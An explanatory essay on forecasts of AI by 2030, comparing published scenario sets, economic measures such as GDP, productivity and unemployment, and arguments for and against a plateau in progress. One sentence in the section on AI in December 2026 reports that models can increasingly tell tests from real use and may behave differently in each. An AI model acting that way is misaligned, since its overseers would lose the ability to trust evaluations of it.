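# AI by 2030: the probabilities of a plateau, human-level AI and self-improving AI, and the effects on work and society

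## What is being forecast, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 mostly concern systems like the ones behind ChatGPT, which are general-purpose models that companies train on very large amounts of text, images and computer code. These systems can write, program and analyse, and increasingly they carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. As of December 2026, the start of 2030 is just over three years away, and opinions differ widely about what will happen by then. In the plateau scenario, AI progress levels off. In the gradual-change scenario, AI keeps improving, but output and jobs stay near their historical trends. In the human-level scenario, AI reasons about as well as skilled people on most cognitive tasks and knows more than any one person. In the self-improvement scenario, AI does most AI research, and each improvement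 speeds up the next.

### Capability, diffusion and impact

A forecast about AI in 2030 may concern how capable AI will be, how widely people will use it, or how that use will affect output, jobs and daily life. People often confuse these questions. Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion is the spread of AI through actual work, which can be measured as the share of suitable tasks for which people use it. Impact is what changes as a result of that use.

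Suppose a model can review commercial contracts as well as an experienced lawyer. A law firm may still not use it, because clients have not agreed to let their documents be shared outside the firm, the insurer has not settled who pays for a missed clause, and a partner must sign off on every review. The capability exists, but diffusion in that firm is zero and nobody's job has changed. Once the firm adopts the model, cheaper reviews might reduce the number of reviewers it needs, or they might create more work if clients send contracts they previously didn't pay anyone to read.

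Someone could be nearly certain that such a model will exist by 2030 and still think it unlikely that the number of human reviewers will fall much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90 percent chance that the model exists by then. If it does, there is a 40 percent chance that most firms let it do most of their reviews. If they do, there is a 30 percent chance that the number of human reviewers falls by a fifth or more. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

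The UK's Government Office for Science changed its method for this reason in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its earlier scenarios treated job losses as part of adoption, but after comments from reviewers it made them a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The gap between capability and use can be large even in an optimistic scenario. The AI company Anthropic published three economic scenarios in September 2026. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 (Nolan, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026), but people use it for only 12 percent of tasks across the economy (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The figures differ partly because knowledge work is only a portion of all work, and the rest of the difference comes from slow adoption.

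### Probabilities over scenarios

A probability distribution over scenarios gives each one a probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. This works only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possible outcome. Many published scenarios do not meet this condition and were not meant to. For example, the Government Office for Science expects the future to mix elements of its five scenarios, or to pass from one into another, and it gives no probabilities for them.

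The four scenarios at the start of this section also overlap when read loosely. AI could reason at a human level in 2029 while output and employment stay on trend because firms are slow to use it. That future fits both the human-level and gradual-change scenarios, so a forecaster who gives each 40 percent has probably counted it twice. Forecasters can avoid this by dividing the futures by capability alone and then asking how the economy would respond at each level.

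The second step calls for conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For events A and B, the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

In another invented example, a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2030 a probability of 40 percent. The forecaster puts the chance of unemployment above 8 percent at 25 percent if such AI arrives and 2 percent if it does not. The overall probability of unemployment above 8 percent is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 11 percent. The 25 percent is a conditional forecast, and a headline that reports it without the condition more than doubles the forecaster's overall estimate.

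Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as growth, and forecasters usually express their uncertainty about it as an interval. An 80 percent credible interval is a range that, in the forecaster's judgement, has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, usually with a 10 percent chance left over on each side. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, saw roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. If the office's errors follow a bell curve, an 80 percent interval would be about a third wider, from roughly 0 to 4.5 percent. That is a wide range for a forecast less than a year ahead in an economy with decades of good statistics, and an interval for the economic effect of AI in 2030 ought to be wider still.

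About eight in ten of a forecaster's 80 percent intervals should contain the truth, which can only be checked over many forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested AI models this way, giving them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asking them to predict the size of 3,068 effects from 39 papers. The models' intervals contained the true result about as often as they should have.

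The year 2030 will happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked in a comparable way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using AI forecasts to structure a range of scenarios, and warns against planning around a single estimate. That seems right, but the probabilities are still useful to a government that has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario.

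### The economic measures and their present values

Most forecasts of impact come down to a few economic measures. The values here are for the United States.

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period, adjusted for price changes. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year, which it seldom does. One good quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom, because growth varies from quarter to quarter and the bureau revises its estimates. The quarterly figure has been as low as 0.1 percent since the start of 2025, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3%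 pace in third quarter*, and the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent.

Longer averages make a better baseline. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, puts average growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects only 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, and that projection already includes some faster productivity growth from the spread of generative AI. Economic models of AI usually measure its effect against the course the economy would follow without AI, so adding the full effect to the 1.8 percent would count part of it twice.

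Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers, machines and buildings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP in private businesses outside farming grew 0.8 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987. Output grew 2.6 percent, while combined labour and capital grew 1.7 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding). Building data centres for AI raises GDP straight away through the spending itself, even if nobody works any better. A lasting rise in TFP would be stronger evidence that AI is making work more productive, though TFP also reflects other influences, such as larger firms becoming more efficient.

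The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. Economists often put it at about 60 percent of US national income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), uses a narrower base, the output of businesses outside farming, and finds 52.7 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest value since the series began in 1947. Because the two figures measure different things, a forecast that the labour share will "fall to 55 percent" means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to.

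The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work, and have either actively looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. The labour force is everyone who is employed or unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed. The labour force participation rate is the labour force as a share of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

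A person who loses a job to AI and stops looking for work is therefore no longer counted as unemployed. In October 2026 the labour force was 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed, a rate of 4.1 percent. If a million of the unemployed had stopped looking, the rate would have fallen to 3.6 percent without anyone finding work. The change would have appeared in the participation rate, which would have fallen from 61.9 percent to about 61.6.

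Something similar happened on a small scale a month later. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Participation fell to 61.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). AI may not have been a cause, since the Congressional Budget Office expects participation to fall gradually for years simply because the make-up of the population is changing.

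### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now work as agents. They can take a goal, plan the steps, use software tools and work for hours with very little help. A common measure of their ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. The research organisation METR measures it mainly on software tasks. According to figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, which is less time than remains until 2030.

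In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited AI's gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the autumn, AI was solving research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. Vivalt notes that AI has also been doing better than people at forecasting geopolitical events.

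AI's abilities are still uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. Any of these weaknesses may have been fixed in the ten months since. Unreliability is more persistent. Leading models still give confident wrong answers when they do not know a fact, and a model with a time horizon of 12 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length. This may be good enough for a programmer who can run the code and see at once whether it works. It is much less useful to the law firm reviewing contracts, because finding a missed clause may take as long as doing the review. Testing has become harder because models can more often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

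OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues think the share probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Weekly user counts are a poor measure of how far AI has spread through work, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses AI to write most of the day's code.

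## How the range of outcomes has been divided into scenarios

Four sets of scenarios for AI in 2030 came out between February and September 2026. Each ranges from limited to dramatic change, but they use different criteria to divide the possible futures.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the first set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, which also appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In March, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presented three scenarios written for a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The UK's Government Office for Science published five in June. In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute,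 added three more.

| Set | What separates the scenarios | Scenarios and thresholds for 2030 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Capability | Time horizon on software tasks. Progress Stalls: 4 hours. Progress Slows: 2 days. Progress Continues: 24 days. Progress Accelerates: over a month | None |
| Karger and colleagues | Capability, at human cost and reliability | Slow: AI handles half of one-day freelance software jobs. Moderate: almost all five-day jobs. Rapid: AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Respondents supply them |
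| Government Office for Science | Capability, then five other factors, including adoption and job losses | Slow Burn and Open Frontier: AI outperforms people at "a minority of cognitive tasks". Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy: AI "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks". Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" | None |
| Korinek and colleagues | Capability and use combined, and the economic effect that follows | Modest: people use AI for 4 percent of work tasks, and GDP is 1.6 percent higher than without AI. Substantial: 12 percent of tasks, GDP 8.3 percent higher. Extreme: 30 percent of tasks, GDP 32 percent higher | None |

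### Capability, use and economic effect

Hobbs and colleagues define their scenarios purely by what AI can do. They score nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the Progress Stalls scenario, those scores are unchanged in 2030. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, seven abilities reach 5, and the other two, handling objects and controlling robots, reach 4.

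The task lengths in the table come from extending METR's measurements of the time horizon. In the stalled scenario, the horizon doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops growing. The speed of passenger aircraft followed a similar path, rising from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. If it continues, the doubling time stays the same, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10 percent faster. The slowed and continued scenarios start from the same point in 2025, but by mid-2030 the horizon is two days in the slowed scenario and 24 days in the continued one.

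Karger and colleagues also describe what AI can do, and they warned their respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. Their test is stricter than the OECD's, because an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and as reliable as a person. A system that finishes 60 percent of five-day programming jobs is well past the OECD's threshold for slowed progress but short of the survey's threshold for moderate progress, which requires finishing almost all such jobs. The survey's scenarios also include much physical work. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes in the slow scenario, and they can help in any home or factory in the world in the rapid one.

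Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 20, 30 or 50 percent of all work tasks in 2030, and that people use it for 20, 40 or 60 percent of those tasks. Multiplying the two shares gives the 4, 12 and 30 percent in the table, compared with about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. An economic model turns these shares, along with assumptions about how much time AI saves and how often it works alone, into figures for output and jobs.

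The three scenarios are meant to span the range of published forecasts. But according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page for general readers, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### How the British government built its scenarios

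Scenario planning means describing several plausible futures and asking how a policy would fare in each. Planners often start from the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five of these "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

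Each one became an axis with a plausible extreme at either end. Picking one end of each of the five axes gives 32 combinations. The office compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or self-contradictory, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The experts were not voting for the most likely futures, so the number of scenarios of a given kind does not measure how likely that kind is. Two of the present five scenarios have slow progress in AI, but that does not make slow progress 40 percent likely. Other planners choose scenarios for variety even more openly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) set three yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether the harm was intended, and collected scenarios for all eight combinations of answers. Where several scenarios fitted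 the same combination, the more severe ones took priority.

The 2026 update has six uncertainties, because it now separates job losses from adoption, and the office scores each from 1 to 5. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability but differ in almost everything else. In Slow Burn, firms are wary of giving AI much freedom, and security scores a fairly good 4. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to matching the best private ones. Many more companies and countries can compete, but criminals can use the models too, and the security score drops to 2.

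The office also left out any action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario. This is sensible, but it makes the scenarios poor forecasts, because a British government facing the mass displacement of office workers in Transformation Economy would presumably respond.

### Where the sets do not line up

The table below matches the four sets to the plateau, gradual-change, human-level and self-improvement scenarios. Most of the matches are rough, and some fail.

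| Scenario | OECD set | British set | Survey set | Anthropic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress Stalls, but at the level of 2025 | None | None | Modest, if use keeps spreading |
| Gradual change | Progress Slows or Continues, if adoption is slow | Slow Burn | Slow or moderate, if adoption is slow | Modest |
| Human level | Progress Accelerates, or the upper end of Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Between moderate and rapid | Any of the three, depending on use |
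| Self-improvement | Part of Progress Accelerates | Take-Off | Part of rapid | Extreme, if adoption is also fast |

Only the OECD set has a true plateau. That scenario, Progress Stalls, puts the software time horizon at four hours in mid-2030, but METR had already measured 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, its programming ability in 2030 would be nearer to Progress Slows. It therefore matters a great deal when progress stops. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, but none of their four main scenarios follows that path.

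The lowest-capability British scenarios are even further from a plateau. A capability score of 1 means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of mid-2026, and in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028.

Despite its name, the survey's slow scenario required a clear advance in AI when the survey opened in October 2025, so its probability overstates that of a plateau. In the scenario, AI completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time horizon in 2025 at about two and a half hours. The time horizon has since passed a working day on METR's tests, although those tests are tidier than most freelance work and do not require AI to be as cheap as a person.

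The gradual-change scenario is harder to place because it depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do. Suppose that by 2030 AI can complete a month-long software project and could affect 30 percent of all work tasks, but people use it for only a tenth of those tasks, the same fraction as in mid-2026. By the OECD's thresholds, this is Progress Continues, the second most advanced of its four scenarios. By Korinek and colleagues' measure, people use AI for 3 percent of all work tasks, which is less than in their modest scenario. None of the British scenarios fits, because the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, which it lists as a limitation of its work. This is a large gap, since very capable AI that spreads slowly is one of the main possibilities for 2030.

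The British scenarios cover human-level AI better than the survey's do. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a person working remotely could do. The two differ in whether people stay involved in most tasks and how many lose their jobs. The survey has no scenario that fits well for someone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly all office work while robots remain clumsy. Two people who both expect this could reasonably choose different scenarios, one moderate and one rapid, and would then appear to disagree about AI.

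None of the four sets has a separate scenario for self-improving AI, because they sort futures mainly by the level that AI reaches or by its effects, and self-improvement is a cause of progress. Hobbs and colleagues list AI's growing contribution to its own development among the drivers of Progress Accelerates, along with larger training runs and new breakthroughs. AI could reach the same level through human research and a lot of computing power. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, but the scenario also requires firms to adopt that AI quickly. If AI took over most AI research in 2029, little of the effect might show up in GDP by 2030. A probability of rapid progress therefore can't be used as the probability of self-improving AI.

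The British scenarios overlap by design. A country could be in something like Augmented Growth in 2029 and in Transformation Economy a year later, as firms stop asking people to check the AI's work.

### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science considered estimating likelihoods outside the scope of its work. Its more general reason for using scenarios is that it sees the future of AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Unlike risk, deep uncertainty can't be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities.

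Korinek and colleagues decline to assign probabilities for a different reason. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and often rest on incompatible frameworks, so they wanted a common way to compare what different assumptions imply. Probabilities would add nothing to that comparison, because if people use AI for 30 percent of tasks, the consequences are the same whether the chance of that happening was 1 percent or 50 percent. Korinek had already explained in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that "profound uncertainty" about the speed and direction of AI led him to scenario planning.

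The detail in many scenarios is another reason for caution. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028 and populist parties that campaign against AI. Such details help a civil servant to imagine the future, but each one makes the whole scenario less likely. The chance that everything in Slow Burn comes true is close to zero, as it is for each of the other four scenarios.

Forecasters reply that a planner who ranks scenarios is already using implicit probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retraining programme costs £1 billion now and would save £20 billion if something like Transformation Economy happened, but nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of that scenario, L the loss avoided and C the cost, the programme is worth its cost on average when

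p × L > C

Here p has to be more than 1/20, or 5 percent, so a government that pays for the programme on these grounds is acting as if it were, even if its scenario document contains no numbers. Planners also judge probability when they choose the scenarios. In 2023, the British office removed 19 of its 32 combinations, partly because they were implausible, which amounts to judging them too unlikely to plan for.

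This reply is right, but it doesn't show that planners need precise numbers. In the example, forecasters who put the probability at 10 and 40 percent would both fund the programme, so the government would gain nothing by settling their argument. It would need to examine the estimates more closely only if one of them said 2 percent. A scenario can also rank high without being probable, because planners consider the size of the loss too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, makes this point with the example of a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely.

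More data can resolve some of this kind of uncertainty, although the British office suggests otherwise. METR's measurements have already made a stall at the 2025 level very hard to believe, and data from the next three years will rule out more outcomes. Forecasters can't use data to foresee an outcome that nobody has thought of, but they can allow for one by keeping some probability for "none of the above".

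Attaching numbers to scenarios also has drawbacks. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) raised its probability of a crash in the AI industry from 15 to 30 percent, then lowered it to 25 after outside reviewers objected that a few weeks of new evidence didn't justify so large a change. The numbers made it possible to see the overreaction and correct it. But the forecast also gives 12 percent to a scenario in which governments restrict access to the best models, and acknowledges that this could happen within several of the other scenarios, so the 12 percent can't simply be added to the rest.

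The Forecasting Research Institute's survey largely avoids this problem through its wording. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's summary of the survey, explains that respondents give the probability that each scenario will "most closely match" the world in 2030. Every future is closest to one of the three scenarios, however badly it fits, so the probabilities can sum to 1. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14 percent on average. They also forecast growth and employment separately for each scenario, so readers can distinguish disagreements about AI from disagreements about the economy.

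The RAND report also recommends asking how the forecasts would change under different policies. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance is of little use to an official who doesn't know which decisions would raise or lower it. The British scenarios could be used to ask this with little change, because their three capability trajectories barely overlap. Forecasters could estimate how likely heavy job losses would be under each trajectory, with and without a particular policy.

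## The case that progress stalls or language models prove overhyped

The only true plateau in the published scenarios starts from the AI of 2025, when many people thought progress was about to level off. Carlini pointed out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that OpenAI's large new model, GPT-4.5, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test. Some people who expected a plateau wrote down their predictions, so we can check how accurate they have been so far.

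### The 2025 argument and its record

Large language models (LLMs) learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. By 2025, companies were adding a stage called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers. A computer can check a sum or test code by running it, but it can't easily check whether a business strategy is good.

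In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expected reinforcement learning to make LLMs reliable at some fixed tasks but not much better at anything else. By the 2030s, LLMs would be "very useful tools that found their niches", but none would work on its own across a wide range of jobs.

Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, attributes the limits of LLMs to their design. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token information passes once through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. The model can't finish a problem that takes more steps than that while producing a single token. It can write out its intermediate steps and read them back, but Lunt compares this to a person who has to write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything except the words on the page. In Lunt's view, LLMs are good at recall and calculation but bad at making the new connections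 behind a clever joke or a scientific discovery.

Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, doubted that anyone knew the limits of LLMs. The laws of physics explain why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but no such law applies to LLMs, and they had already done several things that sceptics had said they couldn't. Carlini asked sceptics to name in advance a result that would change their minds. Ruthenis had come close to this by predicting that AI would not "solve" mathematics and adding that, if it did, the rest of the forecast might be wrong too.

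AI then had a remarkable year in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other results in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. A week earlier, forecasters had expected no proof until 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

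Models also improved outside mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. People who saw a slowdown in early 2025 were partly right about those models, but the best score overall was already rising faster.

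| Prediction from 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" (Ruthenis) | Refuted |
| By the end of 2027, AI still makes no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident (Lunt) | Refuted in mathematics |
| By the end of 2027, people broadly accept that LLMs are levelling off (Lunt) | Very unlikely |
| Reinforcement learning does not carry over to work that is hard to check (Ruthenis) | Open |
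| By the end of 2027, AI has not fully automated AI research or taken many jobs outside a few fields (Lunt) | Still stands |

The idea that LLMs can only solve problems close to those in their training data has also become hard to defend. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out.

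### Work that is hard to check

The best argument for a plateau today is that AI's results in mathematics are real but will not carry over to other work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes this argument in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). Alpöge guided Claude for months, and they relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Medicine and business have no comparable tools. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

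Tests of ordinary work give this argument some support. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 trial in which six models, including the top two on its capability index, attempted tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. In a mid-2026 test of 91 office tasks, the best model fully solved only 3 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by combining several sources. A busy manager might not notice such mistakes.

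The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid projects from freelance websites. In late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard, and by mid-2026 the figure was still below 5 percent, as HCAMag reports in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Even a high score would not show that AI can do most jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas most jobs are not.

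These scores are low partly because a project counts as complete only if every requirement is met. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model has an 85 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The model would complete 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent, of such projects. At 97 percent per requirement, it would complete about 54 percent. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore go almost unnoticed in the scores for a while and then look like a sudden jump.

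AI is also improving outside mathematics, though less dramatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 percent for an earlier model, in about half the time per task. Computers can also check parts of much office work, such as whether accounts balance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything testable, including AI research.

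The sceptics are right that AI is still unreliable at much ordinary work, but test results don't show that it has stopped improving, which is what a plateau would mean.

### Chips, electricity and data

Progress could also stop because companies run short of the computing power they need to train better models. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Those rates can't both continue for long. If the largest run used 5 percent of the world's AI computing power (an invented figure) and the world's total also grew 2.5-fold a year, the run's share would double every year and reach 80 percent after four years.

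The compute used in training runs will therefore probably grow more slowly. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would still multiply it by 16 over three years, compared with 125 at the present rate. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts such a slowdown towards the end of the decade, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that there will be enough chips, electricity and data for a 125-fold increase by 2030.

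Building data centres has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cited Hyperion, a data centre that Meta expected to finish in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. It estimates that companies can build a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, in about two years.

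Getting electricity can take longer than getting hardware. Sterling (2026) reports in *Bubble or Boom?* that some AI hardware is sitting in warehouses until there is power to run it. Memory is another possible bottleneck, because a model has to keep its parameters and its record of a long task in fast memory while it works. Growth has continued so far, though. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, but that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This capacity depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as their speed.

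Data may be the more serious limit. The supply of human writing is finite, and the largest models have already used much of it. Models can produce some of their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its r1 model by having an earlier model attempt hard problems and then training it on the attempts that worked, as Carlini describes. But this method requires a way to tell which attempts worked. Where a computer can't tell, companies pay people to demonstrate the task. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the need for so many demonstrations as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning. A shortage of data would therefore do the most harm on tasks that a computer can't check, where AI is already least reliable.

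Public opposition could add to the delays. People living near proposed data centres often object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus expected a growing backlash that would make AI an issue in the US midterm elections. Ten days after the vote, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) named the Democratic wave as one reason for the fall in AI share prices.

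A large data centre takes about two years to build, so if a town rejects one in 2027, the company will lack that computing capacity in 2029. But the company can usually build elsewhere, perhaps in another country, so local refusals would have to be very widespread to stop progress. A national limit on construction or on new connections to the electricity grid would matter much more.

### Whether investors keep paying

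Four of the biggest US technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, according to Sterling. One estimate puts the total investment needed through 2032 at $10.3 trillion. Peck reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026) that this is 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than America spent on railways, highways or the electricity grid when it built them.

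AI revenue is far behind spending. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford, found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI. Peck explains that the companies have limited time to close the gap because many of the chips lose their value after about five years. The research firm Gartner calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and give investors the return they expect. It forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, or 42 percent of that (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

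Some of the demand also depends on the chipmaker Nvidia, which has invested heavily in companies that buy its chips. It backed a record 129 venture deals (Dina, 2026, *'I don't even need you guys'*). Critics call this circular financing, because part of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. By July, insuring Nvidia's debt cost a record 0.82 percent of the insured amount per year (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the criticism "ridiculous". He has since resigned, and smaller cloud companies now depend on whether his successor keeps investing, according to The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*.

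By mid-November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 percent in six months, and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave had fallen 54 percent. Marcus thought this looked like a bubble bursting, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Anthropic had hoped to be valued at $2 trillion when it went public, but he thought it would now be lucky to reach $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's accounts show why investors disagree. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss nearly twice as large. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion, according to Peck. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. That revenue rate may not last, because it is based on a few good months, and Anthropic has other costs. But its revenue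 has grown much faster than Gartner's discouraging totals might suggest. Goldman Sachs expects the large cloud companies to earn a return eventually, although their AI revenue does not yet cover their spending. Cummings also expects large profits, but later than today's investments require.

Investors could still lose patience and cut funding. Carlini compares AI to the US space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about 40-fold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The comparison is weaker now than in 2025, because AI companies have paying customers, while the Moon landings earned no money.

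If investment fell, companies would build fewer data centres, but the existing ones would remain. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips also deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the amount of compute added each year would keep growing unless spending on chips fell by a third annually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites projections that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. Even at the lower rate, three years of gains would be equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute, although finding them takes experiments that a company with less money might have to cut.

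An investment crash is therefore more likely to slow AI than to stop it. It would cause a plateau only if it were deep and lasting, or if the methods for improving AI became less effective at the same time.

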